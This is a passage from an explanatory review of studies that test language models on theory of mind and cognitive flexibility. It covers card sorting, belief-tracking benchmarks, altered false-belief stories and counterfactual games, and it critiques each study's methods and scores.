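Rocca and colleagues conclude that only frontier models succeed, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only leading model they tested. Gemini also wrote the word sets, so the associations it was supposed to find were its own, and it judged the reasoning. Two of the ten word sets are about a tailor and a surgeon and share the words "fabric" and "scalpel". Each model played only against a copy of itself, which probably made agreement easier than with a different model or a person.

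### Recognising one's own ignorance

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, March 2026) tests whether models recognize when another person knows more than they do. The model plays A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. It reads a story in which the players enter and leave a room, put objects in containers and move them. Nobody outside the room can see what happens inside.

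At the end, the model learns which player will have to name the contents of a container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the player answers, the model can pass without losing points, or lose half a point to ask any player what a container holds or to tell them. If its teammate B must answer, the model should tell B the contents if B missed a swap, and pass if B is already right. If an opponent must answer, it should pass or, in some cases, lie. If the model must answer but left the room while others stayed inside, it should ask B.

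Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 and ten people he recruited through Slack channels about AI alignment. The people did well on every part of the test. Always choosing the same action would score 50% on each part. The table shows results for five models answering without a reasoning trace.

| Model | Does it lack knowledge itself? | Does its teammate lack knowledge? | Is its teammate's belief true or false? |
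|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 50.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.0% | 98.3% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0% | 86.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 91.7% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 90.0% | 63.3% |

Ackerman concludes that the newest models match people at tracking what others know, but that no model does much better than chance at recognising its own ignorance. He also reports that models older than GPT-5 failed every part when they had no reasoning trace, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's score of 90.0%. The four scores of exactly 50.0% suggest that those models took the same action every time, presumably passing, rather than guessing.

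Passing may not be a mistake, though. If B tells the truth, a player who asks loses half a point for asking but is sure to win a point, for a net gain of 0.5. Passing gains p points on average, where p is the probability that nobody has changed the contents. Passing is therefore better when p is above one half, meaning the player thinks the contents are probably unchanged. DeepSeek-R1 made a similar calculation in one of its traces before passing.

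The payoffs can't explain the whole failure, because six models also often answered wrongly when Ackerman asked them directly whether they knew for certain what the container held. They were right 61.5% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the same question about their teammate. The models may be treating the story as complete, as readers normally do, even though they were told in the rules that it leaves out whatever happens while the player is outside.

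The best models no longer showed the deficit when they used a reasoning trace. In one story, C puts an apple in the box and the player leaves. GPT-5 passed its turn without a trace, but when it used one, it worked out that the players still inside could have moved the apple, so it asked B. Traces also stopped models from telling teammates things the teammates already knew, which models often did without them.

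Among models answering without a trace, those that did well on one part involving other players tended to do well on the other such parts, but self-knowledge scores didn't correlate with scores on any other part. This may be only weak evidence that self-knowledge is a separate ability, because no model did much better than chance on it. The differences between the models' scores, such as 15.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B and 62.5% for GPT-4o, may reflect which actions they favoured rather than their ability. With traces, self-knowledge stood out much less from the other parts.

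Ackerman then made the stories more complex. Adding events that changed nobody's beliefs had little consistent effect on models without a trace, but adding belief changes lowered their scores. In one example, objects moved so that an absent teammate's belief became false and then true again. This suggests that the models were tracking beliefs, because a solver relying on surface features should have had as much trouble with the irrelevant events. Belief changes also affected models with traces, but irrelevant events sometimes lowered their scores too. When self-knowledge was tested, these models showed neither effect.

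### Keeping a record of everyone's beliefs

A model can answer a question about one belief correctly and still be wrong about others. Bawatneh and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob leaves. A model may correctly predict that Bob will look in the box but wrongly record that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see her move it, so he should assume that she still believes it is in the box.

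Their benchmark, OmniToM, tests for such errors by having models list the facts and beliefs in 895 stories. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model lists most of the items on a reference list and few others.

| Model | Plain facts | Characters' beliefs about the world | Beliefs about other people's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78 | 53 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 | 48 | 49 |
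| Mistral Small 24B | 86 | 42 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 45 | 31 |

Three of these models' scores fell most between facts and one person's beliefs, and fell no further when the beliefs were nested. This suggests that the first switch is the main obstacle. But the score also depends on how selective a model is in listing beliefs. If everybody in a story can see that an office is occupied, a model may leave this out of each character's beliefs because it is obvious, and lose points for every omission.

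In a separate task, the models received the beliefs and labelled each one as private, public or shared by only some of the characters. Qwen3 32B correctly labelled 89% of the private beliefs but only 8% of the shared ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly labelled 78% of the shared ones.

The models also ranked differently at listing beliefs than at answering questions about them. Gemma 3 27B came second of nine at listing beliefs but last at answering multiple-choice questions about the same stories, scoring 54%.

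The absolute scores are less reliable than the rankings. GPT-5 judged whether a model's beliefs matched the reference list, and replacing it with Llama 3.3 70B raised scores by 14 to 19 points but left the order mostly unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and its lists scored only 73 when Bawatneh and colleagues compared them with human ones for 21 other stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score of 62 may therefore be closer to a realistic maximum than it looks.

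### Making the switch for the model

If models lose track of who knows what, a program can do part of the tracking for them. SimToM (Wilf et al., 2024) uses two prompts. The first has the model cut the story down to the events a character could have observed, and the second has it answer the question using only the shortened story. Once Anne's actions in the other room are removed, even a model that always reports the last known location will say that Sally will look in the basket.

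This isn't enough for nested beliefs, as the story with the window shows. The events that Sally observed include Anne moving the chocolate, but Anne doesn't know that Sally saw this. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, handle such cases with a method called RecToM, which applies the switch repeatedly:

1. The model turns the story into a series of events, with a list of the facts that hold after each one.
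2. It removes everything that Anne couldn't observe, including Sally at the window. Where this leaves a gap, it carries forward what Anne last believed.
3. It does the same for Sally, but starts from Anne's version instead of the full story. In that version, Sally is away when the chocolate moves, so her belief that it is in the basket carries forward.
4. It then answers the plain question "Where is the chocolate?" from the final version.

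If P(a | s) is person a's perspective constructed from source s, the answer comes from

P(Sally | P(Anne | story))

Swapping the names would instead give Sally's view of what Anne believes. Applying the procedure a second time to the same person changes nothing. What Anne thinks she believes is the same as what she believes, so P(Anne | P(Anne | story)) = P(Anne | story).

Lei and colleagues compared the methods on 400 questions from Hi-ToM, a benchmark with up to four layers of nested belief. TimeToM, another earlier method, builds a timeline of each character's beliefs.

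| Model | Step-by-step prompt | SimToM | TimeToM | RecToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.8% | 89.8% | 90.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.3% | 91.3% | 87.8% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.5% | 90.8% | 85.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.0% | 83.8% | 70.3% | 99.5% |

SimToM helped GPT-5.4 a lot but made Gemini 3 Flash slightly worse, so filtering the story doesn't always help. RecToM helped every model, but with GPT-5.4 it used about 6,600 tokens per question, compared with 600 for the step-by-step prompt.

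Much of RecToM's advantage comes from its lists of facts. When Lei and colleagues removed the lists but kept the repeated perspective switching, GPT-5.4 scored 93.0%, about three points better than with earlier methods. The lists added another seven points. Keeping track of facts is not part of the social reasoning being tested, so a low score without help may partly reflect difficulty with keeping track.

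RecToM also relies on the task description for rules about who can observe what. In Hi-ToM, for example, people see what happens in the room they are in, and everyone notices when somebody enters or leaves. Real conversations make it less clear who has observed what. On FanToM, a benchmark of dialogues that people join and leave, models using RecToM sometimes treated a latecomer who caught the end of a discussion as having heard all of it. RecToM still raised GPT-5.4's score on FanToM from 88.0% to 97.5%.

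### What a gain from help shows

Doing one step of a task for a model can show where it was failing. Ackerman replaced the stories in his game with a list of what each player knew or believed, leaving the rules and payoffs unchanged. Seven of the more capable models, answering without a reasoning trace, improved from 64.3% to 97.4% at judging whether a teammate needed correcting. They could evidently choose the right action once they were told what each player knew or believed, so they had struggled to work that out from the story. Seven weaker models improved only from 42.9% to 50.2%, which suggests that they also had trouble choosing an action.

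The same list raised the capable models' self-knowledge scores from 53.2% to 91.9%. This is weaker evidence about which step fails, because the list included the line "Things can happen while you are out of the room," which nearly gives away the answer to a player who had left the room.

RecToM's perfect scores show that a model can carry out each step when a procedure orders them, but not that it would notice on its own that it needed to switch perspectives. An assistant messaging guests about a later party gets no prompt naming the people whose views matter, so its unaided score is a better guide to how it will behave.

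Asking a model about another person's view can make it do worse at acting on that view. Guo and colleagues gave models a picture of numbered blocks on a table, with a partition hiding the largest block from a director on the far side. The director says "move the largest block", and the model has to say which number it will move. Five of six models from the GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families chose the hidden block at most 7% of the time. When first asked which blocks the director could see, all six chose the hidden block more often, by 12 to 88 percentage points, even though they mostly answered that question correctly.

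Guo and colleagues think the extra question changes how models interpret the request. Having already answered about the director's view, a model takes "Which number will you move?" to be about its own. Several comparisons support this:

- Simply stating which blocks the director could see had a much smaller effect than asking.
- Asking how many blocks were on the table, as a control, changed the results for five of the GPT models by at most 5.4 points.
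- Changing the request to "Which number does the director want you to move?" reduced choices of the hidden block by 12 to 76 points.

Choosing the hidden block isn't clearly wrong under the original instructions either, because a director can know about a block without seeing it. When Guo and colleagues added that the director did not know about or refer to the hidden blocks, fewer than 1% of replies reported the director's view correctly but still chose the hidden block.

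In an earlier version of the Director Task for vision-language models, the effect went the other way, and asking what the director could see raised the average share of correct moves from 12.0% to 59.3%. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend running every such test with and without the extra question. They tested GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in their study, only with the question, and it chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies.

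## Cognitive flexibility: changing the rule when the situation changes

Tom can keep track of what Ana and the guests each know and still get the time wrong if he keeps planning around the outdated rule that Ana is home by seven on Fridays. Giving up that rule takes cognitive flexibility.

Updating a belief is different from changing a rule. If Ana texts that she will be back at ten instead of nine, Tom tells the guests to come an hour later, but he is still following the rule of gathering just before she gets home. Flexibility also differs from inconsistency. A friend who suggests a different time in every message will sometimes be right, but only by luck.

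Suppressing a habitual response is also a separate skill from changing rules, because the rule stays the same throughout. In the flanker task, a player sees a row of letters such as BBCBB and presses one key if the middle letter is X or C and another if it is V or B. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave this task to six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models were nearly perfect when all the letters called for the same key. When the outer letters called for the other key, the models were right only about 40–60% of the time, compared with 93–96% for people. de Langis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply have had trouble finding the middle letter. Asking the models to name that letter would help test this.

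### The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test

The best-known test of flexibility dates from the 1940s. Four face-up cards show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The player has to match each new card to one of these by colour, shape or number, without being told which rule applies. A card with three green circles, for example, goes with the stars by colour, the blue circles by shape and the crosses by number. After each choice, the player learns only whether it was right.

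*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) uses a 64-card version in which the rule changes without notice after ten right answers in a row. Each run of ten counts as a completed category. Suppose the rule has just changed from colour to shape. A player who puts the three green circles with the green stars is still using the old rule, which is a perseverative error. Putting them with the yellow crosses is also wrong, but it isn't perseverative, because number was not the previous rule.

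The number of perseverative errors can mislead. The first one after each rule change is unavoidable, since the player can't know about the change until an answer is wrong. Even an ideal player who completes five categories will make about five. But a player who never finds a rule can't persist with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, answering directly from pictures, averaged 1.7 perseverative errors, compared with 6.9 for people. It completed a category in one of its ten runs, and the published averages imply that it made all 17 of its perseverative errors in that run.

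### Human level or far below it

Hao and colleagues tested three models from 2024 and 30 healthy adults. The models received the cards as pictures or as written descriptions, and either answered directly or reasoned in writing first. The table shows the average number of categories the models completed, compared with 4.7 for the adults.

| Model | Pictures, direct answer | Text, direct answer | Pictures, written reasoning | Text, written reasoning |
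|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

Hao and colleagues conclude that the models reach or surpass human-level flexibility when the test is presented as text and they write out their reasoning. De Langis and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they gave six models a written version of the test with 102 cards. These models chose correctly 27–44% of the time, compared with 70–80% for people in earlier studies. Their accuracy didn't improve as they saw more cards under the same rule, so they weren't learning from the feedback. It also fell over the course of the test. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

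The two studies conflict less than they seem to. De Langis and colleagues had the models answer directly, and the models that Hao and colleagues tested also did very badly when they did the same. With text input, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the first rule in only half of its direct-answer runs. In those runs it then made about 32 perseverative errors on average, so it mostly stuck with the first rule after it stopped working. Written reasoning probably explains most of the disagreement, although the studies also used different models and scores.

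De Langis and colleagues deliberately tested the models without written reasoning. People taking the test typically have to answer in about a second, so the researchers argue that it measures automatic thinking. This is a reasonable way to compare models with people under time pressure, but it is less useful for predicting how a model will behave in use, where it can often reason before answering.

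Memory of the card test is unlikely to explain the high scores. Hao and colleagues wrote a version about alien planetary systems, which the models sorted by orbit, atmosphere or number of moons, and the results followed the same pattern. A model could still recognise the structure of the test, but it would have to work out the current rule from the feedback.

The scores depended on the instructions. Hao and colleagues had told the models that the rule would never combine two features. When they removed this sentence, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 4.8 categories to 2.6 and GPT-4o from 4.6 to 3.5, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 5.0 to 4.7. The change made the problem harder because there were more possible rules to consider.

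The wording of a prompt can change which model scores higher. De Langis and colleagues ran each of their five tasks with 30 versions of the prompt. When Qwen2-7B or Llama 3.1 8B led the other by at least ten points under one version, there was a 16% chance that another version would reverse the lead by at least as much.

### Newer models on a harder version

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave card sorting to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, as part of a battery of three tests. The rule changed after five right answers in a row, and a hard version added background colour as a fourth possible rule. If a player needs g cards to complete a rule, the score for that rule is

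5 ÷ g

and the final score is the average over all the rules, with zero for any the player didn't complete.

A perfect score is almost impossible. In the easy version, a sensible player gets the first card after a change wrong and then has two rules left to try. The player completes the rule in six cards, scoring 0.83, if the first one tried is right, or in seven cards, scoring 0.71, if it is wrong. The average is 0.77, assuming that every card distinguishes the rules. The 11 human participants averaged 0.815 on the easy text version, perhaps because some came to expect a change after five right answers.

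The models did best on card sorting in a battery that also covered abstract patterns and searching for hidden tokens. The best models matched or beat people on text. Pictures lowered the models' scores more than people's.

Among weaker models working from pictures, most errors came after the model had already found the right rule. In some cases the model returned to a rule that the feedback had ruled out, which is a failure of flexibility, and in others it drifted away from a rule that still worked, which is inconsistency. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave the models automatic notes that restated their current guess about the rule and the feedback so far. The notes seemed to help on the hard picture version, though the improvement fell just short of statistical significance, so keeping track of past answers may be part of the difficulty.

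Card-sorting performance may be a poor predictor of how well a model handles other kinds of switching. Across the ten models, scores on the hard text version correlated only weakly (0.24) with scores on a separate task-switching test. Ten models are too few to settle the matter, but the result does not support treating card sorting as a general measure of flexibility.

### Following people whose minds change

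*Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DynToM, the benchmark of changing mental states that Saxena and colleagues later used. Unlike card sorting, it involves other people. It has 1,100 stories of five scenes each. In one story, Angela is concerned because Kevin is unhappy at work. When they meet again a month later, he has started to dread going in, and she is more worried. Some questions are about a single scene, such as what Angela believes in it. Others are about whether something changed between scenes, how it changed, or why.

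GPT-4o did best of the ten models, scoring 64.0% overall, compared with 77.7% for people. On single scenes it scored between 81% and 95%, depending on the kind of mental state, and did better than people on three of the four kinds. On questions about change it scored 45–56%, while people scored 74–79%. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its overall score to 61.1%.

The difference between the two kinds of question partly reflects how Xiao and colleagues wrote the answer options. For a question about a belief in one scene, the wrong options include an emotion, an intention and an action, which a model can eliminate just by recognising that they aren't beliefs. Errors about single scenes also carry over to questions about change. When Xiao and colleagues grouped each question about change with the questions it depended on, GPT-4o got the question about change and at least one of the others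 wrong in 50–58% of groups, and only the question about change wrong in 13–18%.

Story length was another auxiliary demand. In seven-scene stories, GPT-4o correctly answered only 26% of questions about changes between the third and fourth scenes. When Xiao and colleagues cut the stories off after the fourth scene, its score rose to 47%, even though the removed scenes came after the change.

DynToM mainly tests updating. A model has to revise its record of Angela's feelings to notice that her worry has grown, but it can keep interpreting the dialogue the same way. In a test of flexibility, a rule that used to predict someone correctly would stop working. For instance, Kevin might say "I'm fine" whenever he is miserable, and then start saying it only when he means it.

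### Changing the payoffs of a familiar game

Another approach is to change the rules of a familiar task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this with 11 tasks, none of them social. For example, models had to add in base nine, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and work with a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero. GPT-4 and three other models of the time beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the originals. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but often relied on procedures that worked only under the usual rules.

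*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to repeated games, including a 16-round prisoner's dilemma, using models from 2024 and 2025. The altered version of the dilemma keeps the move names "cooperate" and "defect" and only swaps the payoffs of 4 and 6.

| What happens in a round | Player's points, original | Player's points, altered |
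|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 6 |
| Player defects, opponent cooperates | 6 | 4 |
| Player cooperates, opponent defects | 1 | 1 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 |

In a single round of the original game, defecting earns more whatever the opponent does. In the altered game, the best move depends on the opponent. If p is the probability that the opponent cooperates, the expected points are

cooperate: 6p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5p

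defect: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

so cooperating is better whenever p is above one third. These are the payoffs of another standard game, the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. Georgousis and colleagues also tested versions in which the moves were called "stag" and "hare", with either set of payoffs.

They measured total points, how often a model cooperated, points per token, and the share of invalid moves. They also recorded the round in which a model "understood" its opponent, defined as the point after which it earned at least as much as the opponent in 90% of rounds. This last measure is a poor guide to understanding because, in both versions, a player who always defects earns at least as much as the opponent in every round, and so gets credit for understanding from round 1.

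When two copies of a model play each other, cooperating throughout earns each 64 points with the original payoffs and 96 with the altered ones. Defecting throughout earns each 32 in both cases. Georgousis and colleagues appear to have swapped their results for the two versions with new names. They report 96 points for each player under the original payoffs, where two players can earn at most 128 in total. The table corrects for this and shows average points with the simplest prompt.

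| Model | Original | New names | New payoffs | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Mistral Large | 61.4 | 52.6 | 66.2 | 96.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 32.0 | 33.0 | 68.0 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.8 | 32.8 | 43.8 | 46.6 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 cooperated both in the original game and after the payoffs changed, so they got top scores of 96 without changing what they did. Georgousis and colleagues nevertheless take these scores as evidence that the strongest models switched from defecting to cooperating when the payoffs changed. Claude Sonnet 4, which they describe as less stable, gives better evidence of flexibility. It defected against its copy in the original game and cooperated in every round when both the names and the payoffs were new.

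Games against a program that alternated between defecting and cooperating are more revealing, because no single strategy is best in both versions.

| Strategy against the alternating program | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 64 | 48 |
| Always cooperate | 40 | 56 |
| Anticipate each move and match it | 48 | 64 |

DeepSeek-R1 averaged 62.6 points in the original game and 47.8 in the altered one. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking averaged 63.4 and 48.8. These are close to the scores for constant defection, which is ideal in the original game but worse than constant cooperation in the altered one. The models started each game afresh, so if they were following an old rule, they had learned it in training, whereas a player in card sorting learns the old rule during the test.

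In rock, paper, scissors, Georgousis and colleagues tripled the points at stake when Paper meets Rock. They expected good players to favour the moves with higher rewards, but at equilibrium a player chooses Rock and Paper one fifth of the time each and Scissors three fifths. Paper can win 3 points, but a player who chooses it too often will lose to Scissors, which never risks more than 1 point. A model that switched to playing mostly Paper could therefore look flexible while making a mistake. Many models kept playing each move about equally often. An opponent who noticed this could play Paper every time and gain two thirds of a point per round on average.

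### Whether the altered version is equally hard

Wu and colleagues point out that a lower score on the altered version shows that a model had memorised a strategy only if the two versions are similarly hard. The usual argument, that a model reasoning from the rules should do equally well on both, depends on this condition. They also used control tasks to check that models had understood the new rules, for example by asking which number comes next in base nine. A model that passes such a check is less likely to have ignored the change, but the full task may still be harder than before.

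The altered prisoner's dilemma is harder than the original for reasons unrelated to familiarity. Against the alternating program, a player can get a perfect score in the original game without predicting any of its moves, but must predict all of them to do so in the altered game. Georgousis and colleagues had no human players, so their study doesn't show how much people's scores would fall.

Their own results partly test this. If the word "defect" triggered a memorised strategy, models should have done better once the moves had the usual stag hunt names. Against the alternating program, they did not. DeepSeek-R1 scored 48.0 with the stag hunt names and 47.8 with the old ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking scored 47.4 and 48.8. Difficulty predicting the opponent, or a general preference for the safer move, would explain these scores better than a habit tied to the word.

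A better control would keep the original payoffs but swap the names, so that "cooperate" is the move that always earns more in a single round. The game would be just as hard, but a memorised preference for "defect" would lose points. A second version could use invented words for the moves. A model that did well with invented words but badly with swapped names would be relying on what it had learned about the names. If it did badly with both, it would probably be having trouble with the payoffs.

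Georgousis and colleagues did something similar with rock, paper, scissors, reversing the rules so that Scissors beats Rock, Rock beats Paper and Paper beats Scissors. They report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed fairly stable, while Mistral Large and, to a lesser extent, DeepSeek-R1 became less consistent and slower to adapt. The reversed game is no harder to solve, so these declines are better evidence that models rely on familiar rules than the lower scores under changed payoffs are.

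## How altered tasks expose shortcuts

Reversing the rules of rock, paper, scissors makes a memorised strategy fail without making the game harder. Researchers alter false-belief stories for the same purpose, but it is harder to tell whether an altered story is a fair test.

Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, proposed two criteria for judging any test of theory of mind. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, summarise them as follows:

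- "Non-merging" requires the solver to attribute a mental state that differs from its own.
- "Mentalizing" requires that no process simpler than theory of mind could produce the right answer.

Quesque and Rossetti reviewed the classic tests and concluded that most of them don't require anyone to represent another person's mental state.

The popcorn story meets only the first criterion. The reader knows the bag holds popcorn and Sam doesn't, but a solver could get the right answer by repeating the label. If the bag is transparent, repeating the label gives the wrong answer. But Sam can now see the popcorn, so she and the reader believe the same thing, and the story no longer meets the first criterion.

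| Solver | Opaque bag | Transparent bag |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the label | Right | Wrong |
| Reports what is in the bag | Wrong | Right |
| Works out what Sam has seen | Right | Right |

Neither story is a valid test alone, but using both exposes a model that follows either simple rule. A model could still pass both by following a longer rule, such as "say what is inside if the bag is transparent, and otherwise repeat the label". Testers therefore need several different alterations.

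### Ullman's eight changes

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) made four changes to each of two stories that GPT-3.5 had solved in Kosinski's first paper. Ullman recorded the probability that the model would continue a sentence such as "She believes that the bag is full of" with each possible answer. In the original stories, GPT-3.5 gave the correct answers high probabilities, 99% for "chocolate" and 98% for "basket".

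| Story | Change | Familiar answer, now wrong | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Popcorn | Sam can't read | Chocolate | 98% |
| Popcorn | A trusted friend has told Sam what is inside | Chocolate | 97% |
| Popcorn | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent | First container | 94% |
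| Cat | The cat sits on the containers, not in them | First container | 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | First container | 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | First container | 99% |

In seven of the eight altered stories, the person knows the truth or can see it. A solver that always reported the real contents or location would get all seven right, so passing them would prove little. These seven stories are more useful as controls for the original stories.

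The exception is the story in which Sam can't read. She can't see into the bag either, so she has no reason to believe anything about its contents. GPT-3.5 was wrong to assign "chocolate" a 98% probability, but "popcorn" would also have been a wrong answer.

Small details of the prompt also affected the answers. For the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favoured the correct answer, "popcorn", by 58% to 36% when it completed "She loves eating" instead of "She believes that the bag is full of". Ullman had first reported that it got "She loves eating" wrong as well, and later traced the difference between the two results to an extra space in his prompt.

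In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) expanded the eight examples into a test of 183 questions about 40 stories. They also added stories in which the label is correct, because Kosinski's first set contained only false beliefs. They gave this test and five others to 15 models, including GPT-4. The models did worse on the altered stories, and the researchers concluded that the models relied on shallow rules.

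Results on the other tests varied widely. One model got 96% on questions about triangles and a circle moving around a house, but the best model on faux pas stories did worse than a program that always gave the most common answer. Models tended to do better on older tests. Shapira and colleagues suggest this is because researchers write harder tests as models improve, but models may also have seen more of the older tests in training.

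### What a failure proves

The argument that these failures reveal a shortcut has three steps:

1. The altered task needs the same ability as the original.
2. The model fails the altered task.
3. Its success on the original therefore came from a shortcut.

Ullman compares this to testing whether a machine can multiply. If it gets 100 small products right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, its average is still 99%, but the one failure suggests that it has no general method. He argues that such failures should count for more than the average.

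The comparison also shows a weakness in the first step. Someone who knows how to multiply may still get 213 × 261 wrong without pen and paper, because they have to keep track of more digits. As with altered games, the argument works only if the new version makes no extra demand that the model might be unable to meet.

The second step depends on the answer key being right, which is doubtful when Sam can't read. Even if both steps hold, a model might track beliefs in some stories and use a shortcut in others. Human participants in the study by Strachan and colleagues also failed many altered stories, but few people would conclude that adults can't attribute beliefs.

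Ullman responds to this comparison with people by arguing that we judge minds partly by what we know about the process behind the behaviour, which is why it isn't rude to ignore a recorded message telling us to have a nice day. Researchers can therefore accept a test as valid for children and still doubt a language model that passes it. This is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof, but to interpret a failure, testers still have to find out which part of the task caused it.

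### Changing the story one step at a time

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025) tried to find which step models get wrong when the container is transparent. In one of their 14 stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model must say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam.

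To get this right, a solver has to infer that Anna can see into the container, that she looks at it while reading the label, and that she recognises the ice cream. Pi and colleagues stated these inferences in the story one at a time and ran each version 20 times.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
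| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She instead recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She instead visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

The first row matches the earlier study by Shapira and colleagues, in which both models scored 18.8%. Guessing would give 50%, so something biased the models toward the label.

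Adding that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. Adding that Anna looked at it helped somewhat, and adding that she recognised what was inside raised GPT-4's score to 90%. The story's format stayed the same, so GPT-4 wasn't simply recognising a familiar puzzle and repeating the label.

In the first (2024) version of their paper, Pi and colleagues worried that "recognises" might work as a hint because it mentions Anna's mind. They later added the last two rows of the table to test this. The sentence about recognising the label is just as long but barely helped, so extra length explains little of the gain. The sentence about visualising produced a gain of 35 points, about half of the full 69. Pi and colleagues treat the visualising sentence as uninformative, but a reader could take it to mean that Anna knows what is inside. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came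 simply from mentioning her mind.

### Auxiliary demand or missing ability

These results weaken the first step of the argument from failure, because the altered story requires inferences that the original doesn't. If those inferences are auxiliary demands, GPT-4 may have been able to attribute beliefs even when it failed. The 2024 version of the paper leaned towards this view, attributing the failures to a lack of general common sense. Keller and Eisenmann likewise say the added sentences spell out implications of a "world model".

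The usual reply is that a robust reasoner should make such inferences without help. Pi and colleagues largely accept this in the 2025 version. They argue that theory of mind includes knowing that a person who looks at something will recognise it, and conclude that the models do something more sophisticated than pattern matching but less robust than human reasoning.

The scores support the reply. Stating the link between looking and knowing helped, but stating that people can see through a transparent container, which is everyday physical knowledge, didn't. The link between looking and knowing is much closer to the ability under test, so GPT-4's failure looks more like a gap in one part of theory of mind than an unrelated difficulty. How serious the gap is depends partly on how well people do, and Pi and colleagues point out that people also did fairly poorly with transparent containers in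 the study by Strachan and colleagues.

### The same reasoning in a different setting

A model could also do well by learning separate rules for each kind of story. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by giving the May 2024 version of GPT-4o two tasks with the same logic but different content.

In the first task, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt states what Jason believes is in each one and which fruit he likes, and GPT-4o predicts which container he will open.

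Jason can have nine combinations of beliefs about the two containers, and he can like apples, oranges or both, which makes 27 cases. Walking to the basket makes sense only if he dislikes one fruit, thinks the box holds only that fruit, and thinks the basket holds some of the fruit he likes. This happens in 4 of the 27 cases, so always answering "box" would be right 85% of the time. A model that combined beliefs, desires and effort fitted GPT-4o's answers better than this simple rule did.

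The second task replaces the containers with two films at a festival, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and replaces the fruit with two genres, action and romance. Each case corresponds to one about Jason and the fruit. Muchovej and colleagues also reversed the question in both tasks, telling GPT-4o what the person did and asking what the person believed or liked.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two tasks |
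|---|---|
| What the person will do | 0.48 |
| What the person believes | 0.78 |
| What the person likes | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and likes together | 0.39 |

Muchovej and colleagues expected correlations near 1 from any solver with a general theory of how mental states cause behaviour. But the two tasks may not be fully equivalent. Waiting an extra 85 minutes is a bigger burden than walking 50 steps, so a sensible person might cross a room to avoid oranges but sit through a romance to avoid the wait. A solver that accounted for this would give different answers in some matching cases. Testing people on both tasks would show how high the correlations should be.

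The researchers also checked GPT-4o's answers against each other within each task. Suppose Jason walks past a box he thinks holds oranges and opens a basket he thinks holds apples. If GPT-4o infers that he dislikes oranges, it should also predict that someone with that dislike and those beliefs will open the basket. Its inferences don't have to match a person's, so a model with an unusual but coherent theory of mind could pass this check.

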